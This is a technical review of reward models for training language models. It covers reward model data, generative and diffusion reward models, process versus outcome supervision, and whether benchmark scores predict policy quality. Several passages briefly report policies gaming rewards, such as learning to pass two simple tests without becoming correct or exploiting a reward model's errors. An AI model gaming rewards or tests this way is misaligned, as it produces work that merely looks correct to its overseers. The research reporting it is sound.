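| Policy | Before PPO | Skywork-Reward-27B | WorldPM-72B | POLAR-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3 8B | 56.5 | 58.3 | 60.5 | 63.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.4 | 49.4 | 49.6 | 56.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 55.0 | 57.8 | 58.8 | 60.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 64.5 | 66.6 | 67.2 | 70.5 |

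Every policy scores highest when trained with POLAR, but POLAR differs from the other reward models in its data, base model and training method, and is the only one given a reference answer during PPO. A second experiment, with InternLM3 8B as the policy, separates the effects of two of these advantages.

| Reward model used in PPO | Policy score, 1.8B reward model | Policy score, 7B reward model |
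|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model, same human rankings | 57.60 | 59.73 |
| With reference answers | 59.45 | 60.76 |
| With reference answers and POLAR pretraining | 62.60 | 63.18 |

Reference answers add 1.9 points with the smaller reward model and 1.0 with the larger one. Pretraining adds a further 3.2 and 2.4 points, respectively. This gain from pretraining is smaller than POLAR's lead over some competing models in the first table, but it comes from a much better controlled comparison.

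To test whether the references had helped simply by giving the policy good answers to copy, the team fine-tuned policies directly on them. InternLM3 8B scored 56.4 afterwards, no better than before, and Qwen 2.5 32B scored 65.8, well below the 70.5 it reached with POLAR.

Reward models without the pretraining stage predicted preferences almost as well as those with it, so preference benchmark results alone would not have shown most of the benefit of pretraining. The benefit of a larger reward model was also clearer after policy training. The versions with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters predicted preferences about equally well, but Llama 3.1 8B scored 52.7 after PPO with the smaller one and 56.3 with the larger.

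Dou and colleagues also trained five POLAR models with between 50 million and 1 billion parameters and fitted a curve to their loss on held-out data:

loss = 0.9 · N^(−0.0425)

Each doubling of the number of parameters lowers the loss by about 3%. The curve fits closely (R² of 0.99), but it predicts how well a reward model distinguishes policies, not how much the model improves a policy.

### Reward models that reason before judging

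A generative reward model writes a critique or chain of reasoning before giving its verdict. DeepSeek-GRM writes its own principles for judging each prompt and then a critique of the answers. RM-R1 reasons at length about the answers before choosing one. Because these reward models are language models, developers can train them by the same methods as a policy. For example, E-GRM, the model in *Reason Only When Needed* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026), first learns to imitate reasoning written by a stronger "teacher" model. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for correct final answers and for reasoning that a separate scoring model rates highly.

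One way generative reward models can use extra computation is to reason for longer. Liu and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3-mini as a judge on JudgeBench at three settings of reasoning effort. It chose the correct answer 74.8% of the time at the low setting, 81.9% at medium and 86.2% at high. Accuracy rose from 69.4% to 89.8% on reasoning questions, but only from 63.0% to 67.5% on knowledge questions. Longer reasoning can expose faulty deductions, but it cannot supply missing facts. The Skywork model, which writes no reasoning, scored 80.0% overall and beat o3-mini on knowledge questions by 9 points.

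A second change is to sample several judgements and take a majority vote. With 32 samples, the smaller version of J1, a generative judge built on Llama, improved from 59.2% to 61.9% on PPE's correctness data, and the larger version improved from 72.9% to 73.7%. If each sample were right 59.2% of the time and errors were independent, a majority of 32 would be right about 85% of the time. The actual gain is far smaller because the model repeats many of the same mistakes in every sample, and voting cannot correct them.

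The 27-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-GRM scores 86.0 on RewardBench in the comparison by Xue and colleagues and 88.5 in the one by Liu and colleagues. The second figure is probably higher because it pools several judgements. Adding a second model that assesses the quality of each judgement raises the score to 90.4.

Reward models that reason before judging beat those that output an ordinary score in some comparisons but not others. On RM-Bench, two versions of RM-R1 with 32 billion parameters scored 79.1 and 83.9, ahead of INF-ORM's 75.4. On RewardBench, both scored below INF-ORM. The Skywork-Reward-V2 model with 8 billion parameters, which uses ordinary scores and better data, later beat both RM-R1 versions on both benchmarks. In all these comparisons, the models differ in data, base model and method.

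Two models built on Qwen 2.5 7B allow a slightly closer comparison. On the five sections of RewardBench 2 other than Ties, an ordinary reward model by Malik and colleagues averages 70.4, while RM-R1 averages 47.3 in tests reported in *Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Reasoning evidently does not guarantee higher accuracy, although the models' training data still differ, and so do their tasks. The ordinary model scores each answer separately, while RM-R1, which is generative, has to choose among the candidates.

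### The cost of scoring

An ordinary reward model reads the prompt and answer once and returns a number, whereas a generative one writes its judgement token by token. To choose the best of 16 answers, an ordinary reward model makes 16 passes, while a generative one that scores each answer by a vote of 32 samples writes 512 judgements. A judge that compares two answers at a time can choose among 16 in a knockout tournament of 15 comparisons, but an early mistake may eliminate the best answer.

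The reward model's compute use matters most during reinforcement learning, when it scores every answer the policy generates. Xue and colleagues measured 3.6 seconds per problem for a generative model that always reasons. At that speed, scoring 100,000 answers one after another would take about four days. Developers can score answers in parallel, but this requires more hardware.

E-GRM reduces this computation by reasoning at length only when a problem seems hard. It first generates five quick answers. If at least four agree, it accepts that answer. Otherwise, it writes several chains of reasoning, and the scoring model picks the best. In the MATH dataset, 58% of the competition problems needed no extended reasoning.

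| Version of E-GRM | Accuracy | Computation (trillion operations) | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 78.4% | 15.7 | 2.2 |
| Always reasons | 75.2% | 23.4 | 3.4 |
| Majority vote in place of the scoring model | 72.8% | 15.9 | 2.2 |
| Always reasons, majority vote | 69.1% | 23.7 | 3.6 |

Skipping unnecessary reasoning cut computation and time by about a third, and accuracy rose by 3.2 points. Xue and colleagues claim larger savings in their text, 49% of the computation and 62% of the time, but their measurements do not support these figures. The 49% appears to be the increase from 15.7 to 23.4, whereas the saving is the decrease from 23.4 to 15.7, or 33%.

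The E-GRM results also call for caution because the paper gives the same accuracy, 78.4%, for a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH, a 14-billion-parameter model on MATH, and E-GRM on a separate set of 500 problems. The MATH test also appears to measure how often E-GRM solves a problem, not how well it judges answers it did not produce. On benchmarks for reward models, the 32-billion-parameter version of E-GRM performs much like RM-R1 at the same size. E-GRM scores 79.2 on RM-Bench and 91.5 on RewardBench, while RM-R1 scores 79.1 and 92.9.

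### Rubrics and reusable instructions

Some generative reward models write a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, before they judge. One language model writes the rubric from the prompt, and a second applies it to the answers. Yue and colleagues found that using a rubric often lowers accuracy. Qwen3 8B averaged 57.0% on RewardBench 2 without a rubric and 50.6% with its own rubrics. The judge in Rubric-ARM, a pair of models trained to write and apply rubrics, scored 62.0% without the rubric and 60.8% with it.

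The team used a language model to classify the causes of 200 failures in each section of the benchmark. The most common causes were missing criteria (34%) and criteria that were too rigid or irrelevant (24%). The rubric writer receives only the prompt, so it cannot identify which difference between the answers will matter.

Yue and colleagues propose writing the instructions once for each domain instead. Their method, Eval-Skill, uses 100 labelled examples to develop a short guide, or "skill", with a procedure for comparing answers and a set of principles. A strong language model drafts five procedures, and the team keeps those that work best on the examples. The model then adds principles based on the judge's reasoning and mistakes. The finished guide goes into the judge's prompt, and the judge's weights don't change.

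| RewardBench 2 section | Qwen3 8B alone | With rubrics from Rubric-ARM | With Eval-Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 52.2 | 47.7 | 64.3 |
| Focus | 74.4 | 77.7 | 80.5 |
| Maths | 59.0 | 51.8 | 71.5 |
| Precise instruction following | 30.0 | 39.4 | 42.8 |
| Safety | 69.6 | 41.1 | 93.3 |
| Average | 57.0 | 51.6 | 70.5 |

Rubrics improved results on instruction following, where the prompt itself states the criterion, but made them much worse on safety. A rubric written from a harmful request may well list the features of a helpful reply, and so penalize a refusal.

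Eval-Skill's gains are large, but the 100 examples come from the same benchmark as the test prompts. The judge can therefore learn from the guide how that benchmark labels answers, such as when a refusal counts as correct, without improving in general. Setting 100 examples aside also leaves only 60 test prompts for instruction following, so the gain there is about eight prompts.

Tests in other domains support this concern. A guide developed for the Focus section lowered Qwen3 8B's accuracy on Factuality by about 11 points. But a guide developed for RewardBench's reasoning section raised the model's accuracy on RewardBench 2's maths by about 12 points. On pairs of medical answers, only the strongest judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, improved significantly.

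Much of the search may be unnecessary for strong judges. DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved from 68.3% to 84.9% on RewardBench 2 with a simpler version of the guide, and to 86.8% with the full method. Yue and colleagues also had judges choose the best of eight answers. Another language model generally preferred the choices made with the guide, but the team did not train a policy.

### Scores that reflect disagreement

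An ordinary reward model gives an answer a single score even if people disagree about it. In one dataset that Wang and colleagues examined, raters' helpfulness scores for the same answer, on a scale from 0 to 4, differed by at least two points in 43% of cases. Their diffusion reward model instead produces a range of scores, using a method borrowed from image generators. A language model encodes the prompt and answer, and a small network then turns random noise into a score in ten steps. Fresh noise gives a different score each time, and the team uses the average of 32 scores as the reward.

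The spread of the sampled scores indicates how uncertain the model's judgement is. When Wang and colleagues discarded the 30% of RMB's helpfulness pairs with the most uncertain judgements, accuracy rose from 80.8% on all pairs to 88.1% on the rest. This is useful if a developer can send uncertain cases to a person. When the model had to decide every case, penalising answers with widely spread scores added less than half a point.

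The evidence for better average scores is weaker. The diffusion model averages 66.2 over five benchmarks (counting PPE's two datasets separately), against 62.3 for ArmoRM, an ordinary reward model trained on the same data. More than half of this gap comes from RMB, where, as explained earlier, the diffusion model's score appears to cover only pairs, while ArmoRM's covers more than pairs. On pairs alone, ArmoRM scores about 72.5, according to the results that Xue and colleagues list. Using that score would reduce the overall lead from 3.9 points to about 2.6. Liu and colleagues also report a higher JudgeBench score for ArmoRM than Wang and colleagues do (59.7 against 53.2). With Liu's figures, the diffusion model's average lead on the benchmarks other than RMB falls from 2.0 points to 0.5.

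On RewardBench 2, ArmoRM scores 66.5, ahead of the diffusion model, which scores 56.5 with one draw and 65.6 with 32. The extra draws take fairly little compute because the large language model runs only once and only the small network runs again for each draw.

Wang and colleagues also trained policies with three reward models, starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, the starting policy scored 59.4. It reached 71.5 with ArmoRM, 73.6 with FsfairX (the ordinary reward model whose encoder the diffusion model uses) and 74.8 with the diffusion model. All three reward models raised the score by at least 12 points, but the diffusion model's 1.2-point lead over FsfairX is small enough that a repeat of the experiment might reverse it.

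The table sets out the main comparisons. "Points" are percentage points or points on a benchmark's 100-point scale.

| Change | Baseline | Gain | What else differed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 million checked pairs (Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B) | Earlier Skywork model, same base | 16.7 points | Both amount and quality of data | Benchmarks; RLHF results also reported |
| Human labelling with guidance and tools | Same reward model before the new labels | 3.2 points | New pairs added | Benchmarks |
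| Two data mixes combined | Better single mix | 1.5 to 8.8 points | More pairs | Benchmark |
| Instruction-trained starting model | Llama 8B Base, same data | 7.9 points | Little | Benchmark |
| 70B starting model | 8B model of the same family | 3.3 to 4.0 points | Less tuning at 70B | Benchmark |
| POLAR-7B | WorldPM-72B | 2.1 to 6.7 points | Data, base model, method and reference answers | Four trained policies |
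| POLAR pretraining | Same reward model without it | 2.4 to 3.2 points | Little | One trained policy |
| Longer reasoning (o3-mini) | Same judge at low effort | 11.4 points | More computation | Benchmark |
| Reasoning only when needed (E-GRM) | Same model, always reasoning | 3.2 points and a third less computation | Little | Maths problems |
| A new rubric for every prompt | Same judge without rubrics | −8.2 to 0.4 points | More computation | Benchmark |
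| Eval-Skill | Same judge without a guide | 11.8 to 18.5 points | 100 labelled examples per domain | Benchmarks and best-of-8 |
| Diffusion reward model | ArmoRM | 3.9 points as reported, less with comparable scores | Little in training; scores not fully comparable | Benchmarks and one trained policy |

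## How much do reward models add on problems with checkable answers?

A program can check answers to many mathematics and programming problems by comparing them with a known result or running tests, so researchers can measure what a reward model adds without asking people which answers they prefer. On these problems, using a reward model clearly beats making a single attempt, but it adds much less to majority voting, which doesn't need a reward model.

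### Measuring the gain

The usual test is best-of-n sampling, with a program checking the final answer of the solution that the reward model picks. A reward model that picked at random would do as well as a single sample. The most that any method of selection could achieve is pass@n, the share of problems for which at least one of the n solutions is right. The reward model's share of the possible gain is therefore

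share recovered = (accuracy of the picked answers − accuracy of one sample) / (pass@n − accuracy of one sample)

Suppose a single sample is right 50% of the time, at least one sample in the set is right for 90% of the problems, and the reward model picks a right answer for 65% of the problems. The reward model then achieves (65 − 50) / (90 − 50), or 37.5%, of the possible gain over a single sample.

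Majority voting is a harder baseline to beat. It takes the most common final answer among the n solutions, so it works well if the policy's wrong answers differ from each other. With eight solutions, three right answers win if the five wrong ones are all different, but lose if four of the wrong ones are the same. If majority voting reached 60% in the example above, the reward model would add only 5 of the remaining 30 points, or 17%.

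Pass@n can overstate the room for improvement. On a multiple-choice test with four options, eight random guesses include the right answer 90% of the time, but nothing in the guesses shows which one is right.

### Scoring whole solutions and single steps

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems, and trained reward models on it that they called verifiers. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem and labelled each one right or wrong by its final answer. The verifier learned to estimate the probability that a solution is correct, so its score has meaning on its own, unlike a score learned from preference pairs.

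When the verifier picked from 100 new solutions per problem, a 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. Cobbe and colleagues equate this gain with a 30-fold increase in model size. But writing 100 solutions with the small model takes over three times as much computation as writing one with the large model, and the verifier must then score them all. Because the large model had only one attempt, it is also unclear how much of the gain came from the verifier's selection and how much from having 100 attempts.

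Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, did separate the two. They drew 96 solutions per problem from a 70-billion-parameter policy fine-tuned on GSM8K. They trained an outcome reward model on final answers, as in the earlier study, and a process reward model on people's judgements of individual steps. With both models, they weighted each solution's vote by its score, which worked slightly better than picking the highest-scoring solution.

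| Method | Wrong final answers | Right answers with flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 41.1% | – |
| Majority vote of 96 | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Voting alone cut the error rate by 19 points, and the reward models cut it by another 7 or 8. The two reward models differed by about nine of the 1,319 test problems, which could easily be chance. Training on steps may have made little difference because the outcome model had already learned to judge them. Its predictions agreed with people's step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that the result may not hold in other domains, because in grade-school mathematics a wrong step rarely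 leads to the right answer.

The scores were also useful for deciding when not to answer. When the system withheld the 30% of answers with the lowest scores, the error rate on the rest fell from 14.1% to 2.7%. However, about 59% of the withheld answers must have been right.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison with models built on GPT-4 and the much harder competition problems of the MATH dataset. They collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions, whereas Uesato and colleagues had labels on only 1,560 solutions. Choosing from up to 1,860 solutions per problem, the process reward model solved 78.2% of 500 test problems. The outcome reward model was only slightly better than majority voting, and the process reward model's lead over both grew with the number of solutions.

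The team also tested the reward models on recent exams, which the policy could not have seen in training. Each method chose from 100 solutions per problem.

| Exam | Problems | Majority vote | Outcome reward model | Process reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10 and 12 (competition maths) | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
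| All | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

The outcome model's small overall lead over voting comes entirely from the competition problems, where the most common answer was usually wrong. It did worse than voting on the other three exams, while the process model beat voting on all four.

These two reward models were trained on different solutions, so they differ in more than the form of their labels. To isolate the effect of the labels, Lightman and colleagues used their large process reward model in place of human labellers and trained smaller reward models on identical sets of solutions. At every dataset size, models trained on step labels did better than those trained on final-answer checks or on the large model's labels for whole solutions, which can mark a solution wrong for faulty reasoning even if its answer is right. Lightman and colleagues attribute the advantage to step labels showing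 where the error is. Most solutions to hard problems contain an error somewhere, so labelling a whole solution "wrong" gives little information.

Their results also suggest why the earlier study found no clear difference. A small number of step labels works about as well as a large number of outcome labels, and the advantage of step labels appears as more of them are used.

### Labelling steps by hand or by continuation

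Lightman and colleagues had people mark each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral (correct but unhelpful, for example) and stop at the first negative one. The labellers knew the right final answer but did not see a reference solution. To get more information from each label, the team mostly showed labellers wrong solutions that the current reward model rated highly. In small-scale experiments, this kind of selection made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient as labels on randomly chosen solutions.

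Labelling by hand is expensive, so many developers estimate the labels instead. They cut a solution off after a given step, have a language model complete it several times, and count how many completions reach the known answer. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) defines the two usual labels for K completions:

soft label = (number of completions that reach the right answer) / K

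hard label = 1 if at least one completion reaches the right answer, otherwise 0

If three of eight completions succeed, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1. Testing every step of a 16-step solution with eight completions per step takes 128 completions. Training needs only the position of the first error. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes OmegaPRM, a shortcut that finds this position by binary search. It tests a step in the middle, continues in the half where the result places the error, and finishes after about four tests, or 32 completions. One misleading test can send the search into the wrong half.

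Such misleading tests are common because the label measures the chance of success from that point on, which is not the same as whether the step is correct. Suppose the completing model has a 10% chance of recovering from a wrong step and reaching the right answer. The chance that at least one of eight completions does so is

1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.57

so 57% of such wrong steps would get the label "correct". On a hard problem, the model may also have only a 10% chance of finishing a solution that is correct so far. In that case, 43% of the correct steps would get the label "wrong".

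### Testing whether a model finds the error

Best-of-n results count only final answers, so they cannot show whether a reward model has learned to judge steps. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), from Alibaba's Qwen team, tests this with 3,400 solutions written by 12 language models. The reward model has to find the first wrong step or recognise that there is none. Up to five mathematicians with doctoral-level expertise labelled each solution, and the team kept only solutions on which three agreed. The team discarded about 30%, probably including many of the hardest cases.

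The score is the harmonic mean (F1) of a, the accuracy on flawed solutions, and b, the accuracy on correct ones:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

One process reward model accepted 95% of the correct solutions to the hardest problems but found the error in only 4% of the flawed ones. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of these two rates, is 7.7, while their ordinary average is almost 50.

Among the labelled solutions with the right final answer, 3.5% contained a flawed step on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. The last two are sets of olympiad-level problems. The solutions came from open models of 2024, and the shares may differ for stronger models. Still, they mean that a right answer on a hard problem is weak evidence that the steps before it were sound.

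Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared reward models trained on different step labels. The Qwen team labelled the steps of 860,000 solutions twice, once by sampling eight completions per step and once by asking a language model to judge each step. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on each set of labels, and a third on the human labels that Lightman and colleagues had published. The team later released two more process reward models, described below. In the table, best-of-8 accuracy is averaged over seven tests, and the share recovered is the part of the gap between majority voting and pass@8 that each reward model closes.

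| Method | Best-of-8 accuracy | Share recovered | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 66.2 | 0% | – |
| Labels from completions, 7B | 65.9 | −4% | 40.1 |
| Labels from a judge model, 7B | 65.3 | −11% | 46.5 |
| Human labels, 7B | 64.9 | −15% | 56.5 |
| Released process reward model, 7B | 67.6 | 16% | 73.5 |
| Released process reward model, 72B | 69.3 | 36% | 78.3 |
| Outcome reward model, 72B | 68.9 | 32% | 38.9 |
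| Pass@8 | 74.7 | 100% | – |

None of the first three reward models beats majority voting on average, and their ranking on ProcessBench is the reverse of their best-of-8 ranking. The model trained on completion labels is the worst at finding errors, even though the judge model labelled the same solutions. On OlympiadBench, it recognised only 41% of the fully correct solutions, compared with 97% for the model trained on the judge's labels. This gap is consistent with the completing model often failing to finish sound solutions to hard problems.

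Zhang and colleagues explain the reversal by noting that best-of-8 counts a right answer as a success even when the reasoning is flawed, so a reward model that correctly marks down such a solution loses credit. Several older process reward models had come to depend mainly on the answer. In more than 40% of the solutions they picked, the last step, which usually contains the answer, had the lowest score.

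Best-of-8 results also depend on how the step scores are combined. The figures for process reward models come from multiplying the scores of all the steps, which makes sense if each score is the probability that one step is correct. Ten steps at 0.95 then give a solution a score of 0.60. But a model trained on completions already predicts the final outcome at every step, so multiplying its scores counts the same uncertainty repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues found that such models did significantly better when only the last score was used. The 65.9 in the table therefore probably understates how well models trained on completion labels can do in best-of-8.

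For the two released models, the team combined both kinds of automatic label, keeping a solution only if the completions and the judge model placed the first error at the same step. In a trial on the 860,000 solutions, only about 40% passed this filter, but a reward model trained on them found errors about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels. Both released models beat majority voting. The larger one is about twice as good at finding errors as an outcome reward model of the same size but leads it by only 0.4 points in best-of-8, so step labels added very little here for a developer who needs only the final answer.

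General language models can also find errors without special training. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, scored 87.9 on ProcessBench when asked to criticise each solution. Among trained step scorers, good labels still help. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports that the Qwen model trained on large-scale step labels had the best overall ProcessBench score in its comparison, while a model trained on automatic pseudo-labels scored very low.

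### Learned rewards or direct checks in training

If a program can check the answer, a developer can use the result as the reward and train the policy without a reward model. Uesato and colleagues compared training with and without a reward model in repeated rounds of sampling and fine-tuning. With direct checking, they kept a random solution that reached the right answer. With an outcome reward model, they kept the highest-scoring of 96 solutions. With a process reward model, they generated 96 candidates for every step and continued from the highest-scoring one.

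| Reward used in training | Wrong answers, one attempt | Wrong answers, majority vote of 96 |
|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned policy) | 41.1% | 22.3% |
| Final-answer check | 35.0% | 20.2% |
| Outcome reward model | 31.2% | 17.8% |
| Process reward model | 34.4% | 17.6% |

Both learned rewards did better than the direct check, even though the outcome model only approximates it. The check accepts any solution with the right answer, even if two mistakes cancel out, while the outcome model seems to have given higher scores to sound reasoning. When training started from a prompted model with no fine-tuning, the share of right answers reached through flawed reasoning was 12.4% with the check and 5.5% with the outcome model.

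Developers have since moved toward scoring answers with a program instead of a reward model. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with rule-based or verifier-based rewards as the dominant way to strengthen mathematical and logical reasoning, citing DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in 2025, as one example. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, gives practical reasons for preferring a program. A program gives the same answer the same score every time, uses almost no compute, and removes the need to run a second model. A learned reward model is an approximation, so the policy being trained can find answers that the reward model overrates.

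According to *VeriGate* (2026), policies trained directly on the scores of a process reward model, which rates individual steps, can still exploit the model's errors without reasoning any better. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects that process reward models bring back, for steps, the weakness that direct checks had removed for final answers. The study by Uesato and colleagues is poor evidence against these concerns because it ran only five rounds of training and chose the best one, which gave the policy little chance to exploit the reward model.

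Direct checks can also reward flawed work, as long as it passes. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, the policy learned to pass two simple tests without becoming correct more often. In mathematics, Zheng and colleagues regard the flawed steps behind right answers as a limitation of training on final answers alone. They did not train policies, so they did not measure how much these flaws reduce later performance.

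### Answers that a program can only partly check

A rule-based checker can fail even when the right answer is known, because it has to recognise equivalent forms such as (x + 1)² and x² + 2x + 1, and many cases are harder. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compares math-verify, a rule-based checker, with language models that do the same job. The open model GPT-OSS-120B gave the correct verdict on 95% of 168 test cases. When the researchers trained policies with each kind of checker, the choice made little difference on competition problems with mostly numerical answers, but a strong language model was highly important when the answers were harder to verify. A language model used this way has a much narrower task than an ordinary reward model, because it compares an answer with a known one and does not have to judge quality.

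Proofs and open-ended problems may have no final answer to compare. Majority voting doesn't work either, since two correct proofs rarely use the same words, so the steps themselves have to be judged. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tests step-level judgement on open-ended problems at the frontier of mathematics. It requires a verdict on every step and counts a step as wrong if it relies on an earlier error, whereas ProcessBench stops at the first error. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* cites recent work that trains step-level reward models with formal verification tools instead of human labels. These tools avoid having to guess from sampled completions whether a step is correct, but they can check only what someone has translated into formal language.

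Outside mathematics, a reasoning step can be logically valid but factually wrong. *PRO-Step* (2026) applies process reward models to systems that search for documents as they reason. Its generative reward model has to check both that a step follows logically and that the retrieved passages support it.

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that rubrics consistently outperform a single overall grade from an automated judge on medical reasoning and scientific questions. But Yue and colleagues found that rubrics often made judges less accurate, so the benefit probably depends on how well the criteria fit the question. The survey also warns that without a checkable answer, every reward is a substitute for the real goal, so a policy is much more likely to earn high scores without reasoning better.

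## Does a higher benchmark score predict a better trained policy?

A higher benchmark score only partly predicts a better trained policy. Benchmark scores predict fairly well which reward models will pick good answers in best-of-n sampling. For policy training, they mostly separate reward models that work from those that don't. Among those that work, a higher score often makes no measurable difference to the policy, and in one set of experiments the highest-scoring reward models led to worse policies than lower-scoring ones.

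Researchers test whether benchmark scores predict outcomes by applying each of several reward models to the same starting policy, with the same settings, and comparing the results with the scores. They usually report a Pearson correlation, which is 1 when outcomes rise in a straight line as scores rise, 0 when there is no linear relationship, and −1 when outcomes fall in a straight line. Its square is the share of the variation in outcomes that the scores account for. Studies that train policies need a separate training run for each reward model, so the correlations for trained policies are based on only seven to seventeen reward models.

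### Reward models with known flaws

Nobody can write down people's true preferences as a formula, so it is hard to measure how far a trained policy falls short of them. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) used a reward model in place of those preferences as the "gold reward", the standard for true quality. (They are a different team from the Wen and colleagues who studied approval of wrong answers.) They trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each served in turn as the gold reward, with the other nine as flawed substitutes, giving 90 combinations.

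For each combination, the team measured how often the substitute ordered RewardBench's answers the way the gold reward did. They also optimised a policy against the substitute, using best-of-n sampling or PPO, and calculated

share of possible gain = (gold reward after optimising for the substitute − gold reward at the start) / (gold reward after optimising for the gold reward itself − gold reward at the start)

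Suppose a policy starts with an average gold reward of 1.0. Optimising it for the gold reward raises that average to 3.0, while optimising it for the substitute raises it to 2.0. The substitute therefore delivers half of the possible gain.

| Link between accuracy and the share of possible gain | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Spearman correlation (uses ranks only) | 0.75 | 0.61 |
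| Mean reciprocal rank of the most accurate substitute | 0.63 | 0.52 |

Accuracy therefore accounts for about 57% of the variation in best-of-n and 41% in PPO. The last row shows how well a developer would do by picking the most accurate substitute. It would be 1 if that choice always gave the best policy and 0.5 if it always gave the second best. A random choice among nine would average 0.31, so choosing by accuracy helps but often misses the best reward model.

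Some features of the experiment favour a strong link. Wen and colleagues built the reward models and the policy from the same Llama model, used the same prompts to measure accuracy and to optimise the policy, and flipped labels, which gives a wider range of reward model quality than a developer would normally choose from. They also set the KL penalty in PPO to zero, which favours a weaker link because it leaves the policy free to overoptimise. The 90 combinations come from only ten reward models, so they carry less information than 90 independent tests would.

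The team also worked out what the link should look like if a reward model's errors were pure noise. Suppose each score is the true quality of an answer, with variance s², plus independent noise with variance t², and both follow a normal distribution. An answer that scores one point higher is then better by an average of d points, where

d = s² / (s² + t²)

The chance that the reward model orders two random answers correctly also depends only on d:

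accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√d) / π

Accuracies of 60%, 75% and 90% correspond to d = 0.10, 0.50 and 0.90, respectively. If all errors were of this kind, a developer could tell from the accuracy how much of a rise in score to believe.

The best-of-n results included outliers that this formula cannot explain. True quality hardly fell with further optimisation when the gold reward was the model trained on unflipped labels. But when the gold reward was the model trained with 15% of its labels flipped, true quality clearly declined for nearly every substitute, including some with similar accuracy. Some errors must therefore have been systematic, with certain kinds of answers consistently scoring too high.

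### Scores predict best-of-n results well

Malik and colleagues tested the link on a much larger set of real reward models, the 113 in the best-of-16 experiment described earlier. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the average score of the answers it chose on seven tests was 0.87. With so many reward models, the margin of error is small (about 0.82 to 0.91).

The factuality section of the benchmark had the strongest link with the results, perhaps because spotting false statements is useful in almost any task. Scores on the maths section predicted results on mathematics and programming particularly well. The Focus and Ties sections were weaker predictors, but none of the seven tests directly measures the skills they cover.

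A strong link between benchmark scores and best-of-n performance is unsurprising, because both tasks only require a reward model to rank a fixed set of answers. According to Malik and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues also used best-of-n sampling to validate RMB, so that validation is evidence about choosing answers, not training policies.

### Seventeen PPO runs

The results differ for the 17 PPO runs by Malik and colleagues. The starting policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, averaged 54.1, and DPO raised its average to 60.3.

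Nine of the reward models were reasonably good and well matched to the policy. They came from the same line of Tulu models as the policy, and their training data included the kind of prompts used in PPO. Their RewardBench 2 scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, but the policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The lowest-scoring of the nine reward models produced a policy that scored 60.2, and the highest-scoring produced one that scored 59.8.

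Another three reward models were matched to the policy but scored poorly, at 42.0, 21.9 and 6.1. Their policies reached 56.4, 54.2 and 38.0. The last five scored well, between 65.6 and 72.9, but had a different starting model or different training prompts. Their policies reached only 54.5 to 58.5.

The benchmark's apparent ability to predict the results depends on which of these reward models the calculation includes. The correlations below come from the published scores. "Sound" means every reward model except the three poor ones.

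| Reward models included | Number | Correlation with best-of-16 | Correlation with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| All except the worst one | 16 | 0.87 | 0.21 |
| All matched to the policy | 12 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| All sound ones | 14 | 0.66 | −0.72 |
| Sound and matched | 9 | 0.72 | −0.26 |

The numbers in the third and fourth rows come from the same experiment, but read alone, the third would suggest that RewardBench 2 predicts PPO results very well, and the fourth that developers should choose the reward model with the lowest score.

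With only nine reward models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.5, so the value of −0.26 doesn't show that better scores do harm. Malik and colleagues also list the nine models' scores on RM-Bench, the original RewardBench and both parts of PPE. The correlations of these scores with the PPO results range from −0.44 to 0.12, and none differs reliably from zero either.

### How the range of models changes a correlation

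Part of the disagreement in the table is a general property of correlations. Suppose every extra benchmark point improves the trained policy by b points, the benchmark scores have a standard deviation of s, and everything else that affects the result (random seeds, for example) has a standard deviation of e. The correlation is then

r = b·s / √(b²·s² + e²)

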